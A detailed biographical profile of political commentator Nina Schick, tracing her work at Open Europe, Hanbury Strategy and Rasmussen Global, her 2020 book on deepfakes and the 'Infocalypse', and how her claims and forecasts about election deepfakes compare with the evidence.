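# Nina Schick: from political consultant to commentator on deepfakes and generative AI

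## Work on European politics and Brexit, 2011 to 2017

Nina Schick is a political commentator and adviser who became known for her book *Deep Fakes and the Infocalypse*, which Hachette published in 2020. She has since spoken and advised on generative AI. She came to the subject from politics rather than computer science, after several years in London working on the European Union, Brexit and election campaigns. She warned politicians early about AI-made forgeries, and she has since made enough forecasts for readers to check her judgement against events.

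A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI so that a person appears to say or do something they did not. Synthetic media is a wider term for any text, image, sound or video made or altered with AI, whether or not it is meant to deceive. Generative AI means AI systems that produce new text, images, sound or video from patterns they learned in training. Disinformation is false information that someone spreads to mislead people, whereas misinformation is false information that someone spreads in good faith.

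### Education and first posts

According to Hachette's *Nina Schick*, a publisher's biography, Schick holds degrees from Cambridge University and University College London and speaks seven languages, including German, French and Spanish. The biography doesn't give the subjects or dates of her degrees. Her German was useful because much of her early public comment concerned German politics.

The dated version of Schick's CV comes from Champions Speakers, an agency that books her for events. Its first entry is for 2011, when she was press and policy research assistant to Adrian Sanders, then the Liberal Democrat MP for Torbay. The agency also lists undated research work for The Sunday Times, BBC Millbank, Spiegel International and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. This account relies entirely on the agency, which has an incentive to make her CV look impressive, though it is unlikely to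 have invented a junior post in a backbencher's office.

### Open Europe

By April 2013 Schick was speaking to the press for Open Europe, a Westminster think tank that wanted a looser and more market-oriented EU. Business people around the merchant banker Rodney Leach had founded it in 2005, and it grew out of the campaign to keep Britain out of the euro. Pieter Cleppe, its Brussels representative for almost twelve years, tells its history in Brussels Report's *15 years of Open Europe* (2020). Its researchers estimated the cost of EU regulation, attacked the common agricultural policy and proposed that regional funds should go only to the poorest member states, an idea the Dutch government took up in 2013. They wanted national parliaments to be able to block EU laws with a "red card". They also sent out a daily digest of the European press, which British political reporters read closely.

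Powerbase's *Open Europe*, a profile on a wiki that takes a critical view of lobbying, covers the same output less favourably. It describes the daily digest as slanted towards stories that helped the case for deregulation, and it traces £680,000 of the think tank's money to Peter de Putron, an offshore financier who also donated to the Conservative Party. Both accounts call Open Europe eurosceptic or close to it, though its analysts concluded in 2012 that EU membership was still the best option for British trade. In the 2016 referendum it backed neither side because, as Cleppe explains, a reformed EU was not on the ballot.

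Schick's job was to explain this position. Open Europe (2014) argued for an "Anglo-German bargain" that would cover migrants' access to benefits and greater powers for national parliaments. It also called for freer trade in services, which it estimated could permanently raise the EU's GDP by up to 2.3 percent, or €294 billion. British reformers needed German support for any of this, so they needed someone who could explain German politics to a London audience.

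Open Europe's *Daily Press Summary* (2013) for 26 April includes one of Schick's comments on the euro. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, had just remarked that the European Central Bank would have to raise interest rates slightly if it had only Germany to consider, while other countries needed easier money. This difficulty is inherent in a currency union, where one central bank sets one rate for economies in very different condition. Schick told The Telegraph that the problem was not new, but that there was "a growing realisation within Germany" of how hard it would be to make a single monetary policy work. The remark was moderate and consistent with the think tank's position.

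European Sources Online's *Open Europe*, a Cardiff University listing, lists her as the author of an Open Europe blog post published on 4 February 2016, in the run-up to the referendum, on how the rest of Europe saw David Cameron's draft deal. Donald Tusk, the president of the European Council, had proposed the deal two days earlier in response to the British prime minister's demands for reform. According to the summary in European Sources Online's *Cameron’s draft deal* (2016), she surveyed the reactions of other governments and the European media. The Anglo-German bargain did not happen. Cleppe recalls that Germany, like Belgium and the Netherlands, did not go out of its way to make concessions, and that the central and eastern Europeans conceded the most, on welfare for migrants. Open Europe judged the outcome "not trivial" but "not transformative".

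Schick's employment at Open Europe is better documented than her exact position there. Champions Speakers dates her post as communications director from 2013, and Powerbase's *Hanbury Strategy* has her in that post until September 2016. Both accounts probably come from Schick herself, since Powerbase used her LinkedIn profile and speakers' agencies normally rely on information from their speakers. The press digest places her at Open Europe in April 2013 and the Cardiff listing places her there in February 2016, but neither gives her job title.

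### Crimea and flight MH17

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, and war followed in eastern Ukraine, where Moscow backed armed separatists and denied that its own forces were involved. Schick analysed the EU's response for Open Europe and explained it on international news programmes. Her recollections come from the introduction to her 2020 book, which Schick published in German as *Deepfakes* the following year. (The German text calls her employer a think tank "of the European Union". Open Europe was private and took no EU money, and the slip may be the translator's.)

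Schick gives most weight to a studio debate with a commentator friendly to the Kremlin, an older man who had once advised Boris Yeltsin, Vladimir Putin's predecessor as president. She tried to explain how the EU was reacting to the Russian attack, but he denied that Russia was at war. They could not agree on the simplest facts, so they never reached the question they had come to discuss, and she remembers the exchange as a disaster. She names neither the man nor the programme, so the story cannot be checked. It does explain much of her later work, because her worry about people having no shared facts began there, three years before she first came across a deepfake.

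On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Schick was again commenting from London studios. European governments were slow to respond. *Downing Flight MH17*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, criticised their unwillingness to confront the Kremlin but acknowledged that proof was still inconclusive. Four days after the crash, Dmitri Trenin of the Carnegie Moscow Center wrote in *The Russian View of What Happened to Flight MH17* (2014) that Russia would see any Western measures as punishment for its policy on Ukraine, whatever had happened to the aircraft.

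Hromadske's *Dutch MP on Tension Between Russia and EU* reports that the investigators nonetheless found that the Buk missile belonged to the Russian army's 53rd brigade, after which the Netherlands and Australia announced that they would hold Russia responsible. The European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible in July 2025. Russia still denies it. These findings support Schick's account that separatists mistook the airliner for a Ukrainian military plane, and that the launcher came over the border from Russia and went back afterwards. She also quotes the British Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which in 2017 treated the propaganda about MH17 as an early case of large-scale Russian information warfare.

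She is less reliable on the organisations behind the propaganda. She describes the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg "troll factory" that posted under false identities on social media, as a new department of Russian intelligence. It was a private company, and the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin said in 2023 that he had founded it. The agency still served the Kremlin's ends, but the distinction matters because a state that works through contractors can disown them.

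### Migration and the 2016 referendum

Schick connects Ukraine to Brexit through the migration crisis of 2015 and 2016. She argues that Russia set off the crisis by bombing civilians in Syria, then exploited it with disinformation in Europe. Her best evidence for the disinformation is the "Lisa case" of January 2016, in which Russian state television falsely reported that refugees had raped a 13-year-old girl in Berlin. The story spread over social media, and demonstrators outside the chancellery accused the German government of a cover-up.

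The first half of the argument is much weaker because the dates do not fit. Schick herself places the great movement of refugees into Germany in the summer of 2015, but Russia's air force did not begin its campaign in Syria until 30 September. Russian bombing may well have made the crisis worse by driving more Syrians from their homes, but it cannot have started it.

Schick argues that in the referendum the Leave campaign pointed to the turmoil on the continent and persuaded voters that staying in the EU was riskier than leaving it. She thinks the campaign's appeal to worries about immigration decided the result.

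Research on the vote gives her a fair amount of support. The political scientists Matthew Goodwin and Caitlin Milazzo used British Election Study data and found in 2017 that a local rise in immigration and a wish to control it both strongly predicted a Leave vote, even after they allowed for the usual explanations of euroscepticism. The reasons voters themselves gave were slightly different. In a poll of more than 12,000 people by the pollster Lord Ashcroft on and around polling day, 49 percent of Leave voters said their main reason was the principle that decisions about the UK should be taken in the UK, and 33 percent said it was control over immigration and borders. The two answers overlap, since a voter who wanted Parliament to decide may have had immigration chiefly in mind.

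Before polling day, Charles Grant, who directed the Centre for European Reform, had already suggested other causes in *Why Britain voted to leave*, an imaginary post-mortem of a Leave victory written for the June 2016 issue of the centre's bulletin (Grant, Tilford and Bond, 2016, *CER Bulletin*). He listed hostility to trade, resentment of inequality and the after-effects of the financial crisis, along with immigration, among the conditions that helped Leave. He also imagined pollsters blaming low turnout among the young. This was a forecast by a supporter of membership and proves nothing about the actual vote, but it shows how many explanations were plausible. Leave won by 52 percent to 48, and about 635,000 people changing sides would have reversed the result. With a margin that small, immigration could easily have been decisive, but so could several other factors.

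### Hanbury Strategy and the Macron campaign

After the referendum, Schick moved from the think tank to consultancy. Ameet Gill, a former adviser to David Cameron, and Paul Stephenson, who had run communications for the Vote Leave campaign, set up Hanbury Strategy in September 2016. The founders had been on opposite sides of the referendum, and much of what they sold was an understanding of what would follow it. According to Powerbase, the law firms Linklaters and Herbert Smith Freehills, the drug maker GSK and Barclays bank hired Hanbury for advice on Brexit. In January 2017 the firm met Raoul Ruparel, who had been co-director of Open Europe when Schick worked there and was by then advising the Brexit secretary, David Davis.

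Champions Speakers lists Schick as an associate director of Hanbury in 2017. Powerbase calls her a "Brexit consultant", which may describe her work rather than give a different job title. It also records two public appearances for the firm that year. In July she spoke about what Brexit would mean for the UK and Germany at the British German Forum, a Foreign Office conference at Wilton Park. She also appeared at France Digitale Day, in a session on who would lose from Brexit. There is little information about what she did for individual clients. Hanbury was not open about such work and had not signed up to the industry's transparency registers or the official register of lobbyists.

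Schick writes that in 2017 she was working for Emmanuel Macron, then a candidate for the French presidency. He is the best-known figure she names from these years, and the same secrecy surrounds this work. Hachette's biography goes further, counting Macron among the "global leaders" she has advised. The agency's dated CV does not mention him.

Some outside evidence on the claim comes from files that hackers stole from Macron's campaign. According to Powerbase, The Times reported on 10 May 2017 that the files contained an invoice from Hanbury and an email from Gill to Ismaël Emelien, Macron's close aide. Emelien had thanked the firm for keeping its help "top secret" and wrote that only he and two other campaign aides could see the material. Hanbury therefore worked for Macron in the same year that Schick worked for Hanbury, and she most likely contributed to the firm's advice. But the reported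 correspondence names Gill and not her, and an arrangement known to so few people in the campaign gives no reason to think she dealt with Macron in person.

Schick says that Russian hackers attacked the campaign two days before the election, and that the same group was suspected of hacking Hillary Clinton's campaign the year before. Her timing is slightly off, because the hackers had stolen the files earlier and the files appeared online on 5 May, two days before the run-off. She was right about the culprits. In April 2025 the French foreign ministry formally blamed Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, for the attempt to disrupt the 2017 election. It identified the hackers as APT28, a group American investigators had already tied to the Clinton hack.

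## Advising Anders Fogh Rasmussen on election interference

By June 2018 Schick was working for Anders Fogh Rasmussen, who had been prime minister of Denmark from 2001 to 2009 and then secretary general of NATO until 2014. She had come across deepfakes the year before, and through Rasmussen she could warn senior politicians about them. Her later claim to have advised Joe Biden stems from this job.

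### Rasmussen's three organisations

Rasmussen set up a consultancy, Rasmussen Global, in 2014 after leaving NATO. It advises clients on transatlantic issues, international affairs and public policy, according to its *About us* page. Its clients in 2018 included large companies and foreign governments. In 2017 he founded the Alliance of Democracies, a non-profit foundation that promotes democracy and free markets and holds the annual Copenhagen Democracy Summit. The foundation created the Transatlantic Commission on Election Integrity, a group of former leaders and experts who wanted to counter foreign interference in elections. Rasmussen Global paid to start the commission and Microsoft added $300,000, according to Roll Call's *Former NATO, DHS Officials Launch Election Interference Commission*.

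Rasmussen announced the election commission in Washington on 11 May 2018 with his co-chair Michael Chertoff, who had been George W. Bush's secretary of homeland security. The commission was private, although Roll Call began its report by saying that the United States, NATO and the EU had launched it. The founders had not consulted the White House, and Chertoff said they didn't "need permission to establish this commission."

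VOA's *Transatlantic Commission to Focus on Election Meddling* reported that the commission had 14 members. Biden, who had left the vice-presidency sixteen months earlier, was the best known. The others included Felipe Calderón, the former president of Mexico; Nick Clegg, the former British deputy prime minister; Toomas Ilves, the former president of Estonia; a former American intelligence chief; a Ukrainian businessman; and two journalists. The commission told the Paris Peace Forum (2018) that it wanted to close the gaps between political parties, between Europe and America, and between policymakers and technology companies.

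Rasmussen was most worried about Ukraine, where he expected Russia to meddle in the 2019 elections. He also advised Ukraine's president, Petro Poroshenko, who stood for re-election that year and lost. Russia did have an interest in the result, but a body that defends fair elections would do better without a co-chair who advises one of the candidates.

### The Copenhagen meeting and the pledge

The commission first met in Copenhagen on 21 and 22 June 2018, alongside the first Democracy Summit. Intelligence officials and technology experts briefed the members on where Russia might interfere next, according to *The Trans-Atlantic Commission on Election Integrity*, an account by the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank whose executive vice-president took part. In a statement that The Washington Times (2018) reported on 2 July, the commission accused governments of preparing for "the last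 disinformation campaign, rather than the next" and warned that technology would soon make it easy for anyone to sow confusion and distrust. It wanted task forces to monitor interference in important elections, beginning in the Western Balkans that year and in Ukraine the next. It also urged the Trump administration to support bipartisan efforts in Congress before the November midterms.

Biden and Rasmussen launched the commission's best-known product, a pledge for parties and candidates, beside the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2019. The European Parliament elections were three months away. Signatories entered their names in an online register, as Expatica's *Warnings of foreign interference in European elections* reported. Eleven politicians and experts, Biden among them, explained the terms in a letter to a newspaper, The Irish Times' *EU must guard against election meddling*.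 They asked candidates to promise:

- not to fabricate, use or spread falsified or stolen material for disinformation or propaganda;
- not to circulate doctored recordings or images that impersonated other candidates, including deepfake videos;
- to be open about any networks of automated accounts, or bots, that they used, and not to attack opponents with them;
- to protect their computer systems and train their staff to recognise attacks;
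- to disclose where their campaign money came from.

The clause on deepfakes preceded the first American laws against election deepfakes, which Texas and California passed later that year. But the pledge was voluntary, and the letter set no penalty for breaking it and named nobody to judge whether a candidate had. The letter also claimed, based on the commission's own monitoring, that bots produced 10 to 20 percent of online conversation around recent elections. It didn't explain how the commission had identified them, which matters because researchers can easily mistake very active people for bots.

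### Two fake Trumps

Much of the commission's work on deepfakes aimed to show politicians and journalists what the technology could do. At the Paris Peace Forum on 12 November 2018, it played a recording in which Donald Trump seemed to announce that he had ordered a nuclear strike on Russia and that Russian missiles were on their way. A data scientist had processed two hours of Trump's speech with software that could then read a script in his voice, according to The Irish Times' *Election meddling to become more sophisticated, forum hears*.

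Rasmussen told reporters in Paris that a convincing fake video still required a voice actor and sophisticated editing skills. The commission estimated that people would be able to make one at home within two years. That estimate was about half right, since by 2020 free software could animate a face on a good home computer, but cheap and convincing voice cloning reached the general public only around 2023.

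The reporters were more interested in whether the West had any right to complain. One asked about the CIA's record of interfering in foreign elections. Chertoff conceded that it had done so in the 1950s but did not think the United States had recently hacked candidates or posed as foreigners on social media. Rasmussen believed Trump would have won the decisive states in 2016 without Russian help, because voters there had suffered from globalisation.

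At the Copenhagen summit in June 2019, delegates watched a more elaborate demonstration, which looked like a surprise video call from Trump. The London company Faculty had made the video for the Alliance of Democracies using two neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples. Faculty's *Donald Trump video highlights deepfake threat at Copenhagen Democracy Summit* (2019) explains the method.

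The first network learned Trump's voice and pronunciation from many hours of his speeches, matched with transcripts. After weeks of training on a powerful computer, it could generate speech in his voice from any text. Faculty then filmed an actor mouthing along to the finished soundtrack. The second network learned how each man's face moved, down to a furrowed brow or an open mouth, from this film and real footage of Trump. It then generated video of Trump in which his head and torso followed the actor's movements.

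The method required a finished soundtrack before filming, so the fake president could only deliver lines written in advance. His conversation with Jeanne Meserve, the former CNN anchor and commission member who chaired the session, was therefore staged. It showed that a well-prepared team could make a president appear to say things he had never said, but not that anyone could yet impersonate him in an unscripted call.

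Faculty and the foundation were also exploring ways to detect deepfakes, though Faculty described no working detector. The commission's other work was on policy. In 2019 it had 15 trainees at a technology policy programme write memos on how to prevent deepfakes, and that December it made two of them nonresident fellows, according to Aspen Institute's *Transatlantic Commission taps Aspen Tech Policy Hub fellows to fight deepfakes* (2019). Erica Greene, a software engineer, was to study how online platforms could design their products to limit malicious content. Ora Tanner, who researched educational technology, was to work on teaching the public about deepfakes.

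Schick's name does not appear in the accounts of either demonstration or the fellowships, and in her book's introduction she does not claim a part in them.

### Schick's part in the commission

Schick writes that when she first encountered deepfakes in 2017, her experience of Russian propaganda helped her see how dangerous they could become. In 2018 she advised Rasmussen on assembling a group of leaders, including Biden, to consider how to protect elections from outside influence, especially the 2020 American election. The group's agenda included deepfakes, and she urged its members to learn about AI and prepare for attacks she considered inevitable.

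*Democracy Perception Index 2018* (2018), an independent report by the Berlin polling firm Dalia Research, confirms that she was in a position to do this. It lists her as director of data and polling at Rasmussen Global and as the company's press contact. Six weeks after the launch, she therefore held a responsible post at the company that had provided the commission's first money. The warning about easily available technology in the commission's July statement also resembles her own, though several of its members and advisers could have suggested it.

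Neither the reports of the launch nor Berggruen's account of the Copenhagen meeting mentions her. This counts only slightly against her account, since journalists at such events name the former presidents rather than the staff. Her account is plausible, but it is the only evidence that she helped assemble the group and warned its members in person.

Speakers' agencies give her grander or vaguer titles. Motivational Speakers Agency calls her "Director of Rasmussen Global", omitting "data and polling", which makes her sound like the head of the firm rather than of one department. It also says she advised the Alliance of Democracies Foundation and was a political adviser to Dalia Research. Both are possible, as the three organisations worked closely together, but in June 2018 she was representing Rasmussen's firm in its dealings with Dalia.

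For the index, Dalia surveyed 125,000 people in 50 countries through mobile apps and websites between 6 and 18 June 2018. The main finding was that 64 percent of people in democracies thought their government rarely or never acted in their interest, compared with 41 percent in non-democracies. Common Dreams (2018) and other outlets quoted Schick's comment that there was "a huge crisis of confidence amongst the electorate".

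The contrast was weaker than it looked because the 41 percent came from the "not free" countries alone, though Dalia also counted "partly free" countries as non-democracies. In the partly free countries the figure was 57 percent, not far below the figure for democracies. Dalia also acknowledged that citizens of democracies may simply be more critical, and that people elsewhere may be afraid to complain.

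Her current agency, the Harry Walker Agency, says she "built" the index and calls it the world's largest machine-learning study of attitudes to democracy. Dalia, which collected the data itself, described the study as an online poll that it had adjusted for age, gender and education. Dalia's founder, Nico Jaspers, now runs Nira Data, which Copenhagen Democracy Summit's *Nico Jaspers* identifies as the company behind the index. Schick helped to launch the index and may have helped to design it, but "built" overstates her role.

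### The claim that she advised Joe Biden

In the introduction to her book, Schick claims only that Biden belonged to the group she helped to assemble and advised. But according to the author's note in the German edition, she has advised both Emmanuel Macron and Biden. In Britain, Hachette also lists Biden among the leaders she has advised, but its American author's note mentions neither man.

Other biographies refer to Biden as president. Schick's own website says she has "advised and worked with" leaders including "President Joe Biden". WWSG (2023), a speakers' agency, and Qlik, a data company she advises, both call him president of the United States. The agency Raise the Bar calls her "Advisor to President Joe Biden", and Grupo BCC includes "advising the President of the United States" among her projects. Harry Walker also calls him president, but says she "briefed" him.

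Most of these biographies are undated, so it is unclear whether the claim grew over time. Agencies also handle such details carelessly. AI Speakers Agency, for example, lists "Former NATO Secretary-General" among Schick's own credentials, apparently because somebody cut Rasmussen's name out of a sentence. Her website has a similar but smaller error, calling Rasmussen "NATO Secretary General" although he had left NATO four years before the work she describes.

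Writers often give people the highest office they have held, even when describing an earlier meeting. That could excuse "President Joe Biden" in a list of names, but not "advising the President of the United States", which any reader would take to mean work for a serving president. Biden held no public office when the commission began. He announced his presidential campaign in April 2019 and took office in January 2021, and there is no evidence that Schick worked for the campaign or the White House.

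Schick may well have spoken to Biden as a member of the commission. He attended the Copenhagen summit in June 2018, and her comment on the index that month suggests she expected to be there too. But the evidence supports only the claim that in 2018 she worked for the firm behind a commission on which Biden sat and, by her own account, advised its members as a group. "Briefed" comes closest to describing this, provided the sentence makes clear that he was then a former vice-president.

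### The commission after 2019

The commission outlasted Schick's known involvement. The Global Democracy Coalition's *The Pledge for Election Integrity* still promotes the pledge as a "golden standard" for parliamentarians, and the summit met again in 2026. The commission brought deepfakes to the attention of senior politicians before most of them had any reason to think about the subject. It is harder to identify an election that the commission protected, partly because nobody can count the attacks its warnings may have prevented.

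In December 2019 Rasmussen warned that deepfakes were ready to multiply the damage from election interference "beyond imagination". Nearly five years later, *Disinformation and Foreign Interference, Susceptibility and Resilience* (2024), by the Transatlantic Commission on Election Integrity and the American National Task Force on Election Crises, reviewed what had happened. Deepfakes had entered politics. In Indonesia, the Golkar party circulated a video of the dictator Suharto, who had died in 2008, endorsing its candidates. In Taiwan, a group close to the Chinese Communist Party posted a fake recording of the businessman Terry Gou on election day, and YouTube and other platforms quickly removed it. But the review called the results "relatively mixed" and found only one election that AI-made disinformation might have changed.

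Two days before the Slovak election of September 2023, which Progressive Slovakia lost, a fake recording appeared on Facebook in which the party's leader, Michal Šimečka, seemed to discuss buying votes from the Roma minority. He denied it at once, but Slovak rules restricted election coverage in the last 48 hours before the vote, and Facebook's policy on manipulated media covered only video.

The commission thought the recording had contributed to Progressive Slovakia's defeat and might have caused it, but its evidence was thin. The party finished about five percentage points behind the winner, and the review included no estimate of how many voters had heard the recording or changed their minds because of it.

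## The 2020 book on deepfakes

Schick wrote her book in a few months, according to Business Insider's *This political consultant wrote a book on deepfakes* (2020), and it came out three months before the American presidential election. Monoray, an imprint of Hachette's Octopus group, published it in Britain on 6 August 2020 as *Deep Fakes and the Infocalypse: What You Urgently Need to Know*. Twelve, another Hachette imprint, published the American edition on 25 August as *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*. Goldmann published the German translation in August 2021, with a new afterword.

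The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA wrongly calls Schick's 2020 book "the first book on AI-generated content", and Speak Out UK, a speakers' agency, wrongly calls it the first about generative AI. An earlier book, *Generative Deep Learning* (Foster, 2019), is a manual on systems that paint, write and compose. In October 2019 MIT Press published *The Artist in the Machine* by the historian of science Arthur I. Miller, which a review in *Leonardo* describes as a study of whether machines can produce art, literature and music.

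Schick's own publisher, Octopus, had released another earlier book, Samuel Woolley's *The Reality Game*, in January 2020. It covers AI-edited video among other new tools of propaganda (Hachette UK, *The Reality Game*, 2020), and its British subtitle began "A gripping investigation into deepfake videos". Woolley gave fake video only one chapter, so Schick can fairly claim that her book was one of the first for general readers to put deepfakes in the title, though only two of its seven chapters are mainly about them.

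### The word "Infocalypse"

The rest of the book is about what Schick calls the Infocalypse, a word she credits to the American technologist Aviv Ovadya. A few weeks before the 2016 election, Ovadya gave a talk with that title to technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area, warning of a crisis of misinformation. Art of the Prank's *Aviv Ovadya and the Coming "Infocalypse"* (2018) reposted the interview in which Charlie Warzel of BuzzFeed told the story.

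Ovadya gave the word "infocalypse" its present meaning, but the word is older. In 1988 Timothy May, a campaigner for private encryption, coined the phrase "Four Horsemen of the Infocalypse" to mock officials who cited terrorists, drug dealers and child pornographers whenever they wanted to restrict encryption.

Ovadya (2018), in *What's Worse Than Fake News?*, called the infocalypse the "infopocalypse" and defined it as "a catastrophic failure of the marketplace of ideas". He thought societies could still avert it. He wanted them to monitor the accuracy of popular news, review the social effects of AI research, build technology to prove when and where a video was filmed, and stop rewarding falsehood with attention and money.

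Schick observes that Ovadya used the word for several ideas. She uses it for the increasingly dangerous and untrustworthy information environment in which, she says, most people already live. This makes the idea harder to test than a prediction of collapse, because almost any bad news can count as evidence of a condition that has no clear beginning and keeps getting worse.

Schick blames the speed of change. Four centuries separated the printing press from photography, whereas the internet, smartphones and social media arrived within three decades. She expected about 5.3 billion people, two thirds of humanity, to be online by 2023. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 5.4 billion were online that year.

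### The argument

Schick begins with an anonymous Reddit user called "deepfakes", who in late 2017 posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces on the performers' bodies. She traces the technology to 2014, when Ian Goodfellow, then a graduate student, trained two neural networks against each other. One generates images, the other classifies images as real or generated, and both improve as they compete.

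The face-swapping programs that spread on Reddit mostly worked differently. One network learned to reduce two people's faces to a shared code for expression and pose, and a separate network for each person learned to rebuild that person's face from the code. To swap the faces, the user fed the code from one person's face into the other person's network.

The second chapter follows three Russian disinformation campaigns against the United States from the Cold War to 2020. Schick described the 2016 campaign in *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media*, an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (Wiblin and Harris, 2021). Staff of the Internet Research Agency created online communities for groups such as Texan secessionists, gun owners and black Americans. They posted flattering material until real Americans joined, then introduced political grievances as the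 vote approached. Schick doesn't claim to know how many votes this changed, and thinks it's lazy to say Trump won only because of Russia.

She is less careful with statistics. In *Russia is global master of deep fakes*, an extract from the book, she cites Oxford researchers who found online disinformation operations in 28 countries in 2017 and in 70 by 2020. She uses the figures as evidence that other states are imitating Russia's attacks. But the researchers counted countries where a government or party manipulated opinion on social media, mostly at home. Their 2019 report named only seven countries that Facebook and Twitter had linked to foreign operations.

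Her mistakes about the Internet Research Agency and the migration crisis both make the Kremlin appear to have had more control over events than it did.

Her third chapter, on division within the West, has lasted better. She argued that Americans were doing more damage to their own politics than foreigners were, and that much of the disinformation came from Trump's Twitter account. She wrote that the country might be approaching a "tipping point" beyond which its democracy could no longer cope.

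The fourth chapter covers the rest of the world. In the 2021 interview, the example Schick gave was Myanmar. The country came online almost overnight, and people there used Facebook to incite genocide with "cheapfakes", images edited by ordinary means or taken out of context.

Chapter five covers deepfakes already in use, and chapter six covers Covid-19. In chapter six, Schick describes how Zhao Lijian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, shared an article claiming that the virus came from America. She also mentions some 34,000 fake coronavirus products that Interpol had intercepted, which stretches the Infocalypse to cover ordinary counterfeiting.

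In the last chapter, Schick asks readers to understand the problem, defend themselves and fight back. Understanding means learning how disinformation works and who spreads it. For defence, she recommends accurate information, technical tools and regulation of AI. Fighting back means working together to expose campaigns, as CNN, Facebook, Twitter and the research firm Graphika did with a Russian-linked operation in Ghana.

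Her most hopeful example is Estonia, which taught schoolchildren about disinformation and had volunteers challenge it online. She conceded to Wiblin and Harris that this is easier in a small, homogeneous country with an obvious aggressor next door. The United States has to deal with disinformation from its own citizens as well.

### The Obama video and the meaning of "deepfake"

Schick opens the book with a YouTube video from April 2018 in which Barack Obama appears to sit in the Oval Office and insult Donald Trump. The filmmaker Jordan Peele made it with BuzzFeed as a public service announcement to show how easily people could spread convincing forgeries, according to BuzzFeed's *The Information Apocalypse Is Already Here, And Reality Is Losing* (2020). About 7.5 million people had watched the video by the time of the book's German edition.

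AI produced only part of the video. Peele impersonated Obama's voice, and a BuzzFeed producer used ordinary video software to paste Peele's moving mouth and a new jaw over footage of the president. The producer then ran the result through FakeApp, a free face-swapping program, for more than 56 hours to smooth it. The video therefore demonstrated what a professional impressionist and a media company could do in 2018. Its makers never meant anyone to stay fooled, and partway through, the screen splits to show Peele speaking the lines.

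In a passage of the English text quoted by the American book-review magazine Kirkus, Schick reserves "deepfake" for synthetic media that serves as disinformation or misinformation. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, points out that this definition excludes the Obama video, although Schick calls it a deepfake on the preceding page. In the German edition, she applies the word to any media that someone has altered or made with AI, and adds that experts have not agreed on a definition. This broader definition includes the Obama video, but also harmless film effects. Habgood-Coote's own definition also has a problem, since it would include a photograph from a camera with AI autofocus. Any count of deepfakes in an election therefore depends on the definition the researchers chose.

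### Denying real footage

Schick worries more about people who stop believing anything than about people who believe a fake. She thinks the public can learn to be wary of forged video, as younger people already are with filters and computer-generated influencers. But once everyone knows that video can be forged, a politician can dismiss a real recording of a bribe as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend".

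Schick had just submitted her manuscript when the video of George Floyd's murder appeared in May 2020, and she expected somebody to call it a fake soon. Winnie Heartstrong, a Republican candidate for Congress, then published a 23-page paper arguing that Floyd had died in 2016 and that someone had put his face on another man's body. Few people noticed. Schick told Wiblin and Harris that such a claim might do much better by 2024 or 2028.

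Experiments support part of her argument. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested false denials on more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation gained support when people had read about it, but the tactic was much less effective when people had seen it on video. The denials did not reduce general trust in the media. The researchers ran these experiments before convincing AI video became common, so video may now offer less protection against false denials.

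The courts have so far coped with claims that real evidence is fake. A lawyer for Guy Reffitt, who took part in the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, suggested that evidence against him might be AI-made, but the jury convicted him. Doubt spreads more easily outside court. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, The New York Times reported that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had posted a "proof of life" video amid doubts about whether footage of him was real. This is close to what Schick feared, except that the public doubted real footage without a guilty politician claiming it was fake.

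### Reviews and endorsements

Kirkus and Reaction, a British online magazine, reviewed the book favourably but briefly, and neither reviewer tested Schick's facts. The Kirkus reviewer called her argument "well-mounted" and recommended the book to readers interested in the criminal side of technology, but listed putting words in Obama's mouth among hackers' tactics for swaying opinion, apparently mistaking Peele's warning for an attack. Reaction's reviewer found the book "thoroughly depressing" but important, and thought the chapter on the West the most striking.

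Twelve also quotes Nick Cohen of The Observer, who wrote that the book "hits you like a punch in the stomach". Readers can't infer much about Cohen's full opinion from one sentence chosen by the publisher.

The other praise consists of endorsements, which publishers collect to sell a book. Hachette prints tributes from Adam Boulton of Sky News, Greg Williams of WIRED and the Conservative politician Ed Vaizey. Most of the other endorsers were political journalists and broadcasters, who could judge whether Schick wrote clearly about politics but were less well placed to judge what she wrote about AI.

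Academics have mostly cited Schick as an example of alarm about deepfakes. Habgood-Coote begins a list of apocalyptic predictions with her "fucked-up dystopia", a phrase she took from Peele's script.

### Deepfakes in elections

Schick expected the US election of November 2020 to show where democracies were heading, and thought it only a matter of time before someone used deepfakes in a campaign. Forged video played no important part that year. Synthetic faces did appear, mainly to disguise people's identities. In September Facebook removed a network linked to the Internet Research Agency, whose fake news site, Peace Data, listed invented editors with AI-generated portraits. In October NBC News found that the portrait of the supposed Swiss analyst behind a dossier on Joe Biden's son was also AI-generated.

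Trump did much more harm with the ordinary lie that his opponents had stolen the election, which led to the attack on the Capitol. Schick had been right to expect the greater danger to come from within the country.

She overstated foreign interference in the 2020 US election. She told Wiblin and Harris that Russia had again attacked voting infrastructure and that China was among the states trying to interfere. American intelligence agencies had reported a month earlier that they saw no persistent Russian effort of that kind, unlike in 2016, and that China had considered trying to influence the result but had not done so.

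In the same interview she said deepfakes had done so little political damage because older kinds of disinformation already worked very well and a sophisticated fake video was still hard to make. She blamed "hysterical" reporting for fears that a fake Kim Jong-un might start a nuclear war. Yet Hachette had encouraged such fears by advertising her book with a warning that deepfakes could "swing Presidential elections", and so had Rasmussen's commission by playing a fake Trump announcing a nuclear strike. Schick said in the interview that she had worked with an AI company in 2018 to clone Trump's voice for those same leaders.

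By 2024 convincing fakes were cheap to make, so that year's elections were a better test. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined cases from around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI presenters to protect themselves from their government. For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan judged that similar fakes would have cost little to make without AI. They concluded that misinformation depends mainly on people's demand for it.

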